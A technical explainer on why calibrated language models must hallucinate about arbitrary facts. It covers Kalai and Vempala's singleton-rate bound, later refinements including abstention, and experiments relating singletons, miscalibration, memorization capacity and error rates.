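For the lunches, at 99% confidence, the factor in brackets is about 0.9999, so practically everything new the model writes is false. For birthdays, any unseen notice has at most a 1 in 365 chance of being true, so with 99% confidence at least 72% of a model's innovation is false. Corollary 1 gives no lower bound for birthdays at that confidence unless the singleton rate is above 82%. The newer bound is stronger here because it multiplies the innovation rate by a factor, while the older one subtracts a fixed amount that can be larger than the singleton rate.

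This formula doesn't include the size of the training corpus, n, but the version of Kalai and Vempala's bound that makes no assumption about frequencies does. Its error term is about K(n + 1)/(δ|U|). For the lunches, at 99% confidence, this term exceeds 1 after about 10,000 documents, and the bound becomes vacuous. Even at the lowest confidence, it is vacuous once n exceeds |U|/K − 1, or about a million. Das and Srivastava show that this is a limitation of the bound and doesn't mean that enough data could eliminate hallucination. More data can reduce how much a calibrated model has to innovate, but nearly all of its innovation about arbitrary facts will still be false.

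Their results are much weaker when they start from the missing mass. Without an assumption about frequencies, they can prove only that

innovation rate ≥ missing mass/(K + 1) − miscalibration

The factor K + 1 allows for an extreme case in which one unseen truth shares a group with K seen statements. Calibration then spreads the unseen truth's probability evenly over all K + 1 statements, leaving it only 1/(K + 1) of that probability. With 620,000 true statements and a missing mass of 20%, the guaranteed innovation rate is about 0.00003%, and even a tiny miscalibration reduces it to zero. Kalai and Vempala's bound of 17% is far more useful for estimating how often a calibrated model hallucinates, as long as their assumption about frequencies is roughly right.

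Das and Srivastava also cover confidence levels so high (δ below 2K/|U|) that both older bounds fail. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate divided by K + 1. A model that spreads its unseen output thinly must put some of it on false statements, because only K unseen statements are true, and a model that concentrates on one unseen statement has almost certainly picked a false one. This bound is again tiny when K is large.

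A developer with access to the training data can estimate the innovation rate directly, by generating text and measuring how much of it makes statements that aren't in the corpus. Miscalibration is harder to estimate because it depends on the true distribution of facts, which is often unknown outside controlled experiments, as Miao and Kearns point out in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025).

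## Does the bound hold when a model is asked a question and may decline to answer?

People mostly use language models by asking them questions, and a model can reply that it doesn't know. Kalai and Vempala's theorem doesn't cover questions or the option to decline. Kalai and colleagues added both in a September 2025 preprint, whose final version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. They again find that a calibrated base model's error rate on arbitrary facts can't be much below the singleton rate. Their proof compares writing statements with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. It needs a much weaker form of calibration than the older proof, and it gives a useful bound for birthdays, where the older theorem usually gives none.

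### The is-it-valid task

The simplest case is a model that writes statements without a prompt. Plausible statements are either valid or errors, and the proof assumes that real text contains only valid ones. In the is-it-valid task, a program must label each statement it receives as valid or an error. Half the statements come from real text, and the other half are errors chosen uniformly at random.

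Any language model can be used to label statements as valid or as errors, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Kalai and colleagues label a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. A model that wrote only errors, all equally often, would give each error a probability of 1/|E|.

In the birthday town, 18,200 of the 18,250 possible notices are errors, so the threshold is 1/18,200. The model from the previous section prints each of the five notices it has seen 14% of the time, and each of the other 18,245 about once in 61,000 notices. The threshold rule therefore labels the five notices as valid and everything else as an error. This is correct for all 18,200 errors but wrong for the 45 true notices the model hasn't seen. If those 45 make up 35% of what the newspaper prints, they make up 17.5% of the statements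 in the task, which is the misclassification rate.

Theorem 1 of the *Nature* article holds for every language model:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of real text above it. From here on, δ measures miscalibration rather than the allowed probability of failure, as it did in the previous section. The model prints the five notices 70% of the time and the newspaper prints them 65% of the time, so δ is 5%. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 35% − 0.3% − 5% = 29.7%. The model's actual error rate is 29.9%.

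### The proof

The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. The classifier wrongly accepts every error above the threshold. Each such error has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the task, because errors make up half of the task and are all equally likely. The model generates each one with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is over twice that weight. The model's error rate above the threshold is therefore at least twice the misclassification rate there.

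At or below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid statements that it rejects. Real text is all valid and makes up half of the task, so the share of real text below the threshold is twice the weight of these mistakes. By the definition of δ, the share of the model's output below the threshold is smaller than this by at most δ. Only a little of that output can be valid, because there are |V| valid statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest is errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

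The same proof works when the model responds to questions. The threshold then applies to the probability of a response given the question, |V| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any question, and |E| becomes the smallest number of erroneous ones. A question about a birthday has 364 erroneous responses and two valid ones, the correct date and "I don't know".

The bound would also apply to a model that produced each response all at once, because the proof uses only the probabilities of whole responses. In the OpenAI preprint, Kalai and his co-authors therefore reject the explanation that models hallucinate because they write one word at a time and, after writing "Adam Kalai was born on", have to continue with some date.

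### Why pretraining should make δ small

Kalai and Vempala's 2024 theorem compares the model with real text in every group of equally probable statements. The new theorem makes only one comparison, taking all statements above the threshold together. If a model printed Ada's notices too rarely and Chen's too often by the same amount, δ would not change as long as both stayed above the threshold. A model that prints all 18,250 notices equally often has a δ of zero, since none of them exceeds the threshold. This makes the theorem stronger, because it covers every model that meets a condition that is very easy to meet.

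δ is also easy to measure. An auditor can collect real statements and statements written by the model, compute the model's probability for each one, and compare the share of each group that falls above the threshold. Generative calibration, by contrast, may be infeasible to compute.

Kalai and colleagues argue that cross-entropy, the standard training loss described earlier, pushes δ towards zero. Suppose someone multiplies the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by a number s, then rescales everything so that the total is 1 again. If a is the share of real text above the threshold and b is the share of the model's output, the loss changes by

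ln(1 + (s − 1)b) − a ln s

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is b − a, and its size is δ. If δ isn't zero, moving s slightly in one direction lowers the loss, so training hasn't reached a local minimum. In the town example, setting s to about 0.8 would reduce the five notices from 70% of the model's output to the correct 65%.

But that correction would improve the loss by less than 0.01 bits per notice, so training has to find very small improvements before δ is close to zero. The argument also uses the loss on new text from the source, while developers minimize the loss on their training corpus, which contains no unseen statements. A network trained on the same corpus many times could keep lowering its training loss by moving probability from unseen statements to memorized ones, which would increase δ. This matters less if the developer uses each document only once, because the network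 then always trains on documents that are new to it.

Measurements mostly support the argument. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained further on example conversations were both trained with cross-entropy loss and were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which developers had then trained to favor preferred responses over rejected ones, was significantly miscalibrated. So the choice of loss seems to matter more than whether training continues after pretraining. The OpenAI preprint reproduces a similar result for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards.

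### Errors that a better model can avoid

The theorem applies to any kind of error, including errors about systematic facts. If a model's design prevents it from distinguishing valid responses from invalid ones, it will generate invalid ones however much data it is trained on.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a trigram model, which uses only the last two words to predict the next. The model must complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so it gives "her mind" the same probability q each time. It is wrong with probability 1 − q on the first prompt and q on the second, which averages to one half for every q.

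The main theorem gives no useful bound here, because each question has only one wrong response. A separate theorem covers questions with C possible responses, exactly one of which is valid:

error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × lowest misclassification rate

The lowest misclassification rate is the best rate that any model of the given design can achieve with any threshold. For the trigram model, this rate is one half and C is 2, so the bound is also one half. This theorem has no δ because it doesn't allow abstention, so it doesn't need a calibration condition to exclude models that avoid errors by always abstaining.

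Another example is counting letters. DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered 2 or 3. Models like this one receive text in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spells the word out and correctly finds one D. The OpenAI preprint concludes that R1 is a better model for this task, assuming that the two had similar training data. This kind of improvement isn't possible for questions about a stranger's birthday.

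### The theorem for arbitrary facts

Kalai and colleagues model arbitrary facts as answers to questions. Each question has a fixed probability of coming up and a fixed list of possible answers, such as the 365 dates in a year. They draw the correct answer from this list uniformly at random, independently of all other questions. When a question comes up in real text, the response is correct with a fixed probability α, which can differ between questions, and is otherwise an abstention. Each answer has only one wording.

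A singleton is now a question that has exactly one answer in the training data, not counting abstentions. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples, which does include abstentions. For any training algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. There is also an efficient algorithm with δ = 0 that has, again with a probability of at least 99%,

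error rate ≤ singleton rate − singleton rate/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N

With enough data and many wrong answers per question, the two bounds nearly meet at the singleton rate.

### Drawing the answers after training

The central step of the proof concerns questions with no answer in the training data. Because the data contain no information about the correct answers, Kalai and colleagues can treat those answers as if they were drawn at random only after training, when the classifier is already fixed, much as in the 2024 proof.

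Suppose that for one unseen birthday the classifier accepts k of the 365 dates. The correct date, drawn afterwards, is one of the rejected dates with probability 1 − k/365. On average, the classifier also accepts a fraction k/365 of the wrong dates. The correct date and the wrong dates each have half the weight in the task, so the expected misclassification rate is

½ × (1 − k/365) + ½ × k/365 = ½

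The result is the same whether the classifier accepts all dates, some or none. Doubling this result gives an expected contribution to the bound equal to the whole missing mass. Here, the missing mass is the probability that the next example answers a question with no answer in the training data.

An algorithm could still be lucky on some questions, but the answers are independent, so good and bad luck nearly cancel out over many questions, provided no single unseen question makes up much of the total. This condition almost certainly holds, because a common question would probably have had an answer somewhere in the training data. The last step replaces the missing mass with the singleton rate, using the concentration results described earlier with a small adjustment because abstentions don't count as answers.

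This treatment of lucky guesses makes the theorem useful for birthdays. At the same 99% confidence, Kalai and Vempala's bound subtracts 0.82 for them, however large the corpus is, while the new bound subtracts 2/364, or about 0.0055, plus a term that shrinks as the corpus grows.

### How much data the bound needs

Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 20% and δ is zero. The bounds then depend on the number of training examples as follows:

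| Training examples | Minimum error for any algorithm with δ = 0 | Maximum error of the best known algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | no bound | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

With 10,000 examples, the term (35 + 6 ln N)/√N is 0.90, so the lower bound is negative and rules nothing out. It becomes positive at about 330,000 examples. For a bound on birthday errors alone, only examples about birthdays count towards N, so a corpus needs many millions of them to bring the bound close to 20%.

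The true minimum is probably higher than the table shows, because Kalai and colleagues round several expressions up to get a short formula. The unrounded expressions in their proof give a minimum of about 17% instead of 8% for a million examples, but still give no bound for 10,000.

### No errors on singletons

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate?*, an explanation of the research by the software vendor Galileo, makes the mistake mentioned earlier. It applies the minimum error rate to the singletons themselves, although its own example is a researcher whose birthday the model has never seen.

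The algorithm behind the upper bound is a counterexample. It stores every answer in the training data, including those that appear only once. For a question with no stored answer, it abstains as often as real text does and otherwise picks one of the possible answers at random. With a singleton rate of 20%, a large corpus and no abstentions, it correctly answers every question it has seen, including the singletons, and these make up about 80% of future questions. It gets the other 20% wrong 364 times out of 365. The minimum error rate of about 20% is therefore an average over questions with error rates of zero and 99.7%.

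Kalai and colleagues also prove that this algorithm is calibrated at every threshold, not just at 1/|E|. So requiring the model's output to match real text at every threshold would still not force errors on singletons.

### Does 20% of singletons mean 20% of errors?

The *Nature* article by Kalai and colleagues repeats the preprint's claim that if 20% of birthday facts are singletons, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is a good approximation to the theorem, but "at least" is slightly too strong, because the lower bound is always somewhat below the singleton rate and δ reduces it further. With very large amounts of data, the algorithm that reaches the lower bound has an error rate of about 19.95%, because it guesses a few birthdays correctly.

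The first percentage has to be a share of training examples rather than of people, as explained earlier. The second is a share of questions, weighted by how often each one comes up in the training data. A model with a 20% error rate may be wrong about far more than 20% of people, because the people it hasn't learned about are the ones who seldom come up.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume that the training data contain dialogues with the same mix of questions that users ask, and they suggest that error rates may be even higher when this assumption fails. But users will see fewer errors than the theorem predicts if they ask mostly about celebrities, and more if they ask about their neighbors.

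### "I don't know" in the training text

The obvious remedy is for the model to abstain whenever it hasn't seen the answer. Suppose that real text always answers, and that questions with no answer in the training data make up 20% of future questions. If a model handles all other questions perfectly, its error rate and δ depend on what it does with these:

| Response to unseen questions | Error rate | δ |
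|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates | 19.9% | 0 |
| Abstains half the time, otherwise spreads it evenly | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Always abstains | 0 | 20.0% |
| Always gives the same date for a given person | 19.9% | 19.9% |

Most people would want the third model. Its δ is 20% because "I don't know" makes up a fifth of its responses but never occurs in real text. In the first three rows, abstaining adds one percentage point to δ for every percentage point of error it avoids. The theorem allows all four models, but cross-entropy training favors the first. The last model is as badly calibrated as the one that always abstains but avoids almost no errors, so miscalibration helps only if it comes from abstaining.

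In this example, the model that always abstains is miscalibrated because nobody in the training text says "I don't know". Adding such responses to the text would not solve the problem. Suppose the developer adds one abstention for every answer, so that only half the responses to each question are answers. A model that imitates this text will abstain on half of the unseen questions and guess on the other half. Its error rate over all questions falls from 20% to 10%, but it gives only half as many answers, and a fifth of those are still false.

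The model could instead abstain on every unseen question and answer more of the others, keeping its overall abstention rate at 50%. It would then make no errors, but δ would be 10% because real text contains correct answers to half of the unseen questions, and this model gives those answers no probability. Matching how often people abstain is therefore not enough for calibration.

Replacing answers in the training text with abstentions can increase the number of errors. Suppose that all questions are equally common and that the text contains an average of 1.6 answers per question. About 20% of questions have no answer in the text. If the developer replaces a random half of the answers with "I don't know", about 45% of questions have no answer left. A calibrated model will guess on half of these, so its error rate over all questions rises from about 20% to about 22%.

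In all these cases, abstentions in the text reflect what its writers knew, while the model's errors depend on its own training data. A web page whose author doesn't know Dora's birthday provides no information about whether the model has seen that birthday elsewhere. So a calibrated model must still innovate, in Das and Srivastava's sense.

Abstentions in the training text lower the minimum error rate more when they are concentrated on questions about obscure facts. The theorem allows α to differ between questions, so it covers the case where writers nearly always answer questions about famous people and nearly always abstain on questions about obscure ones. If writers answer only one in ten of the questions that the model hasn't seen answered, a calibrated model needs to guess on only one in ten of them. If 20% of questions are in this group, the minimum error rate is about 2%. The singleton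 rate already reflects this, because it counts only questions with an answer and divides that count by all training examples, including the abstentions.

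## Do trained models follow the predicted relation?

The bounds are theorems, so an experiment can't refute them. If a trained model had a lower error rate than they allow, one of their assumptions would have to be false for that model or its data. To test the inequality, researchers would have to measure a model's singleton rate, miscalibration and error rate, and check whether the error rate is at least as high as the formula requires. The same measurements would show how close the error rate is to the bound. Most existing studies only vary the singleton rate and see whether errors rise with it. The theorems don't guarantee that they will, because the bound can rise and still be well below a model's error rate.

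### Film facts and word pairs

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025; revised 2026) reports the most direct experiments so far.

The researchers began with 20,000 facts from the film database IMDb. Each fact is a sequence of six entries: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. Any sequence that isn't on the list counts as false, so a program can check everything a model generates. To vary the singleton rate, they chose how many copies of each fact to make and drew 5,000 training statements from the enlarged list. They mostly took the numbers of copies from power laws, which give a few facts very many copies. Changing the exponent varied the singleton rate over a wide range. Bell-shaped distributions gave all facts similar numbers of copies, so they produced only a narrow range of rates.

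The researchers trained a bigram model, which predicts each entry from the one before it. Because they had set the true frequencies, they could compute the model's miscalibration. To do so, they sorted statements into bins by the probability the model assigned them, with each bin's lower edge 10% below its upper edge, and compared the model's total probability with the true total in each bin.

As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about zero to about 50%. This doesn't violate the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate. At a singleton rate of 100%, the bound allows a hallucination rate of 50% if miscalibration is at least about 41%. This calculation also subtracts 9 percentage points for sampling error, at 99% confidence. Miao and Kearns omit the sampling term as negligible, which it would be for a large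 corpus but isn't for 5,000 statements. They use the bound as a guide and don't check it strictly.

A bigram model also makes many errors unrelated to missing data. After "science fiction", it picks a year from all the science fiction films in its training data, regardless of which film it has just named. It can therefore give a film the wrong year even if the right one appeared many times in training. When the singleton rate is low, the 5,000 statements cover fewer films, so there are fewer to confuse. Part of the correlation may come from the smaller number of films rather than from the missing mass.

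Models that used more than one preceding entry hallucinated less. A model that used all the preceding entries would only repeat its training statements, so it would never hallucinate. It would still satisfy the bound, because it would assign no probability to unseen facts, so its miscalibration would be at least as large as the missing mass.

### Invented biographies

For the revised version, Miao and Kearns trained neural networks on 10,000 invented biographies. Each gives a person's name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer, which a program picked from lists of very different lengths (100,000 names but only 174 majors). These facts fit the theory better than the film facts do, since nothing about an invented person's name or college indicates where they were born. The wording also varies, so one biography might use "was born on" where another has "birthday is".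 Miao and Kearns repeated some biographies more than others to make training sets of the same size with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%.

They used these sets to fine-tune (train further) T5-small, T5-large, GPT2-medium and GPT2-large, four models with fewer than a billion parameters each. They measured two kinds of error. The hallucination rate, which Kalai and Vempala's theorem is about, is the share of statements that are false when the model writes freely. The inaccuracy is how often the model's most likely answer is wrong when it completes a prompt such as "[Name]'s birthday is". A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

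Models trained on sets with low singleton rates learned faster, hallucinated less and recalled more facts correctly. But all the sets were the same size, so those with fewer singletons contained fewer different biographies and repeated them more often, which made them easier to memorize. A lower singleton rate therefore reduces both the theoretical lower bound on errors and the avoidable errors above it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

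In the theorem, the lower bound rises by one percentage point for each additional point of singletons and falls by one for each additional point of miscalibration. Miao and Kearns warn that in practice the coefficients "fluctuate significantly", so nobody can use the formula to predict a particular model's hallucination rate. Their experiments establish a correlation under controlled conditions, but don't test whether the inequality holds or how tight it is. Kalai and colleagues write in their *Nature* article that follow-up experiments have largely corroborated the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration. That is fair for the direction of the relationship, but its predicted size remains untested.

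### Making a model miscalibrated on purpose

If miscalibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate, a developer might reduce hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating a model. Miao and Kearns tried this by giving some training examples extra weight. In the film experiments, upweighting 312 of the 5,000 statements raised miscalibration and in some cases halved the hallucination rate. The effect was largest when the singleton rate was high. It disappeared when they upweighted nearly all the statements, since increasing every count by the same factor leaves the probabilities unchanged.

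In the biography experiment, they trained T5-small normally for the first two thirds of the run, on data with a singleton rate of 27.65%. In the final stage, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. Miscalibration rose and stayed high, while the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. They conclude that the repetition did not compromise accuracy, because inaccuracy ended at about the same level as before it. But inaccuracy would have kept falling slowly with ordinary training, so the repetition left the model less accurate than it would otherwise have been.

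The results depended on the type of model and on when the repetition took place:

| Models | Repetition in the last stage | Repetition in the first stage | Repetition in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small, T5-large | Less hallucination | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| GPT2-medium, GPT2-large | More hallucination | 8–10% less hallucination | Little or no change |

T5 models read a whole input before they write an output, while GPT-2 models continue a text. Most current chatbots are built like GPT-2, so the 8–10% reduction is probably a better guide to them than the 40%. The increase in hallucination in the GPT-2 models is consistent with the theorem, because although miscalibration lowers the minimum error rate, a model well above that minimum can become more miscalibrated and make more errors at the same time.

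Miao and Kearns think that repetition works by making the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so that it writes about them more often and writes less often about subjects where it would have to guess. They acknowledge that the model may therefore keep bringing up the repeated facts. They compare this to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model that constantly mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features. They also warn that too much repetition might make a model worse at learning rules, such as those of arithmetic.

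They picked the examples to repeat at random, and suggest that repeating only singletons, the facts that appear once in the training data, would work better. A model may well get these facts wrong, so repeating them could reduce avoidable errors. It would not give the model any information about people missing from the data.

### Discoveries and hallucinations

Correct guesses about unseen facts also come from the missing mass. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore predicted that models trained on data with more singletons would make more discoveries as well as more errors. They tested this with two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it.

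They built training sets with singleton rates from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten points, rather than measuring the rate in an existing corpus. In their main task, the model received a description of a material's structure and properties and had to give its exact chemical formula. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test materials first appeared in a September 2025 copy. A singleton was a chemical system (a set of elements, such as iron and oxygen) with only one example in the training set. In a second task, the models proposed changes to 200-letter DNA sequences, and a sequence was a singleton if no other training sequence overlapped with it on more than 150 letters.

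Discoveries rose steadily with the singleton rate in both tasks and for both models. With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found the right formula for 21.3% of the test materials when it had trained on no singletons, and for 27.8% when every system was a singleton. More time to reason increased discoveries but did not remove the trend. For unseen materials from the 2024 copy of the database, hallucinations rose along with discoveries, as predicted.

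The theory also predicts that miscalibration will weaken the trend. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by making three or five passes over the same data in the final stage of training gpt-oss-20b. Discoveries then stopped increasing with the singleton rate, while calibration error increased with it. Extra passes helped when there were few singletons, but a single pass worked best when there were many.

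These results are hard to connect to the missing mass because the Good–Turing estimate requires independent draws from one source, and these training sets were deliberately constructed. A set with one example from each of 10,000 chemical systems has a singleton rate of 100%, while a set with two examples from each of 5,000 systems has a singleton rate of zero. The first set leaves fewer of the database's systems unseen. The true missing mass should therefore fall as the singleton rate rises, whereas the explanation requires it to rise.

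Uzunoglu and colleagues checked whether the number of different systems could explain the trend. They built sets of 10,000 examples that all covered the same 5,000 systems. In the set with no singletons, every system had two examples. At a singleton rate of 40%, 4,000 systems had one example each and the other 1,000 had six each. Discoveries still increased with the singleton rate, so the number of systems can't be the whole explanation. But the sets also left the same systems unseen, so a larger missing mass can't explain the increase either.

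The experiments therefore show that the make-up of the training data affects both discovery and hallucination, for reasons that are still unclear. They test a correlation, not the bounds themselves. Calculating the bounds requires knowing how likely an educated guess is to be right, which Uzunoglu and colleagues say is difficult to estimate.

### Invented references

References to books and articles fit the pattern poorly. Few of them should be singletons, yet language models became notorious for inventing them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a lower bound on the error rate. If the singleton rate for references is near zero, the bound is near zero too, and therefore very loose.

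Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is poor models. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same training text. The network's design may not suit the task, or training may have left it with unsuitable parameters even though it could store the titles. This explanation is broader than Kalai and Vempala's earlier suggestion of limited capacity.

Letting a model look up references in a database built from its training data would help to test this explanation. The database should remove most of the errors if the model invents references because it failed to store the real ones, but it can't help if the real ones were missing from the training data. Kalai and Vempala give this as a reason to let models consult such a database, even though it adds no new information.

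However, neither paper counts how often references appear in a training corpus, so the low singleton rate is a reasonable guess about how people publicize their work. Some invented references may also arise because the request has no correct answer, as in Kalai and Vempala's example of a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". A lawyer who asks for rulings that support a mistaken legal claim may be making the same kind of request.

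### Medical codes

Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, found almost no relation between how common a medical concept is and how often models invent a code for it. They asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to label phrases in 272 hospital discharge summaries with codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalog of clinical terms. They counted a code as hallucinated if it didn't exist in the catalog's March 2025 US release. When the models had to produce codes from memory, they hallucinated between 11% and 19% of them.

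The correlation between a concept's frequency and its hallucination rate was −0.04. This is statistically significant, but frequency explains less than 0.2% of the variation. The theory seems to predict a much stronger effect.

But Born and colleagues estimated frequency by counting concepts in 100,000 discharge summaries, not in the models' training data. Discharge summaries normally describe a condition in words and don't give its SNOMED code. A model needs to have seen the concept together with its code, and those pairs may be rare in the training data even when the concept is common in hospitals. Consistent with this explanation, many of the phrases that led to the most hallucinations were abbreviations that doctors often write, such as MCV and MCH, which are routine blood measurements.

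Even accurate counts from the training data might give a weak correlation, because a perfect learner's error rate drops sharply between zero and one appearance and then stays flat, while the coefficient Born and colleagues used measures how well a straight line fits. They did find slightly more hallucinations for more specific concepts, with a correlation of 0.09, and suggest that general codes are better represented in training data.

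Many of the errors were also avoidable. The last digit of a SNOMED code is a check digit, calculated from the other digits. In most tests, more than 99% of the malformed codes had the wrong check digit. Although the code for a given disease is an arbitrary fact, the check digit follows a rule, so a model that could do the calculation could reject most of these malformed codes without having seen the correct ones.

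Hallucinations almost disappeared when the models could choose from five codes retrieved from the catalog. GPT-5.2 invented no codes, and each Claude model invented only one. The models still often chose the wrong code or missed a phrase. The study reports a correlation with a quantity other than the singleton rate, and it doesn't test the inequality or how tight it is. The theorems also apply to base models, whereas all three of these models had received further training.

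### What a direct test would require

There appears to be no published study that measures the singleton rate, miscalibration and error rate of a large model trained on ordinary text. One reason is that outsiders can rarely see the training data of commercial models, as Das and Srivastava note. Some developers do publish theirs. Uzunoglu and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that several groups have compared models' recall of facts with how often those facts occur in pretraining data, and found that recall is much worse for rare ones. This is again a correlation, and it concerns how well models store facts that are in their training data, whereas the lower bound on errors comes from facts that are not.

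Counting singletons in a real corpus would require extracting its facts and recognizing each one in every wording. Small mistakes can change the estimate a lot. Suppose 1,000 statements include 100 singletons and 200 facts that appear twice each, and the rest concern facts that appear many times. The singleton rate is 10%. If the software fails to match the two wordings for a tenth of the 200 pairs, it adds 40 false singletons and raises the estimate to 14%. If it wrongly merges different facts, the estimate will be too low. Researchers would also have to choose a denominator, because a real page contains many facts while the 2024 theorem assumes at most one per document. Copied pages can also hide singletons, as described earlier.

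Miscalibration is even harder to measure, because a model spreads the probability of a fact over all the ways of writing it. Researchers would have to add up the probabilities of a huge number of sentences and compare the total with how often people state the fact, which might be once in a billion documents. Sampling helps only with fairly likely statements. Uzunoglu and colleagues estimated calibration error from 16 answers per question, which is too few to distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million. The weaker condition in the *Nature* theorem is much easier to check, since it needs only one threshold, but Kalai and colleagues assume a single way to write each fact.

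Researchers also need to know which generated statements are false. Das and Srivastava propose measuring the innovation rate instead. In a small experiment with n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it, the innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate according to all five judges. This supports the link between innovation and hallucination, but doesn't test how either relates to the singleton rate.

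The most practical direct test would probably use one kind of fact with a fixed format, such as birthdays, and a base model whose training text is public. Researchers would need to set aside some of the text before training and draw their questions from it, because the training text contains no unseen birthdays. They would also need a lot of data, since the *Nature* theorem gives no positive lower bound for small samples.

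A model that got many of the birthdays in its training data wrong would easily pass such a test, because its error rate would be far above the lower bound. The bound is at real risk of failing only for a well-calibrated model that reliably recalls its training data, since nearly all of that model's errors would be about people missing from the data.

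## Does a larger model lower the floor?

Larger models usually forget less of their training text and so make fewer errors, which can look as if the floor itself were falling.

### Unseen, unstored and unrecalled facts

A model can get a birthday wrong because the date never appeared in its training text, because the date appeared but the model didn't store it, or because the model stored it but can't recall it when asked. Only errors on dates that never appeared count toward the statistical floor. More parameters and more training can reduce storage failures, and better prompts or time to reason can reduce recall failures.

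Suppose 20% of the questions that users ask are about people missing from the training text. With invented figures for everything else, and ignoring lucky guesses, four models might compare as follows:

| Model | Never seen | Seen but not stored | Stored but not recalled | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20% | 30% | 15% | 65% |
| Large model | 20% | 4% | 6% | 30% |
| Large model that reasons before answering | 20% | 4% | 2% | 26% |
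| Ideal learner | 20% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The large model makes fewer than half as many errors as the small one, although the same 20% of people are missing from the training text of both. As model size increased, total error would fall steadily and then level off at 20%. Only adding text about the missing people could lower that floor.

### How much a model can store

Picking out one of 365 equally likely dates takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5, bits of information. A model's parameter count limits how many such facts it can store.

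Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this limit with invented people. They gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, wrote these up as short biographies, and trained models on nothing else. Each person's details, excluding the name, contain 47.6 bits. Models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters could store about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width. At that rate, storing the names and details of 10 million people takes about 260 million parameters. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training barely reduced this capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

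Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. They measured memorization as the number of bits the trained model saves in encoding the strings. As they added strings, the total memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling parameter precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added bits were not used for memorization.

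By the lower of these two estimates, the same details for 8 billion people would fit into about 190 billion parameters, again without names. The largest open-weight models have over a trillion. But a real model must also store everything else it learns. Morris and colleagues note that current models train on at least 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, which leaves less than 0.04 bits of storage for each token read. When they trained small models on real text, the models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. With larger datasets, the models retained less about particular passages and relied more on general patterns.

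### How often a model must meet a fact

The ideal learner in the theorems needs to see a fact only once, but the models Allen-Zhu and Li studied needed 1,000 exposures to each fact to store 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit. An exposure is one encounter with the fact in any wording, so a single pass through the web may expose a model to the name of a capital a million times and to a little-known person's birthday once.

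Other text in the training data makes rare facts harder to retain. When seven eighths of the training text was useless for the task, capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 with 100 exposures per fact, but by only 1.3 with 1,000 exposures. Putting a special marker in front of every useful passage, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia article, limited the reduction at 100 exposures to a factor of 2. Capacity therefore depends on training as well as on the number of parameters.

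Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models reproduce more of their training text word for word as model size, the number of copies of a passage, or the length of the prompt increases. The amount grows roughly with the logarithm of each.

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, came closer to testing singletons in a real corpus. They used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training text, and searched that text for people, places and other entities named exactly once. They then asked multiple-choice questions with four options about the passages that mention them:

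| Subject of the questions | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequently named entities | 87% | 88% | 92% |
| Entities named once | 54% | 61% | 68% |
| Events after the models' release | 33–34% | 36–38% | 44% |

The models had clearly retained some facts about entities named once, but far from all of them. Random guessing would give 25%, but the largest model scored 44% on events it could not have seen in training, so the answer options must contain clues. If its accuracy was the same on the singletons it hadn't stored, it had stored roughly 44% of all the singleton answers, and the smallest model had stored roughly 30%.

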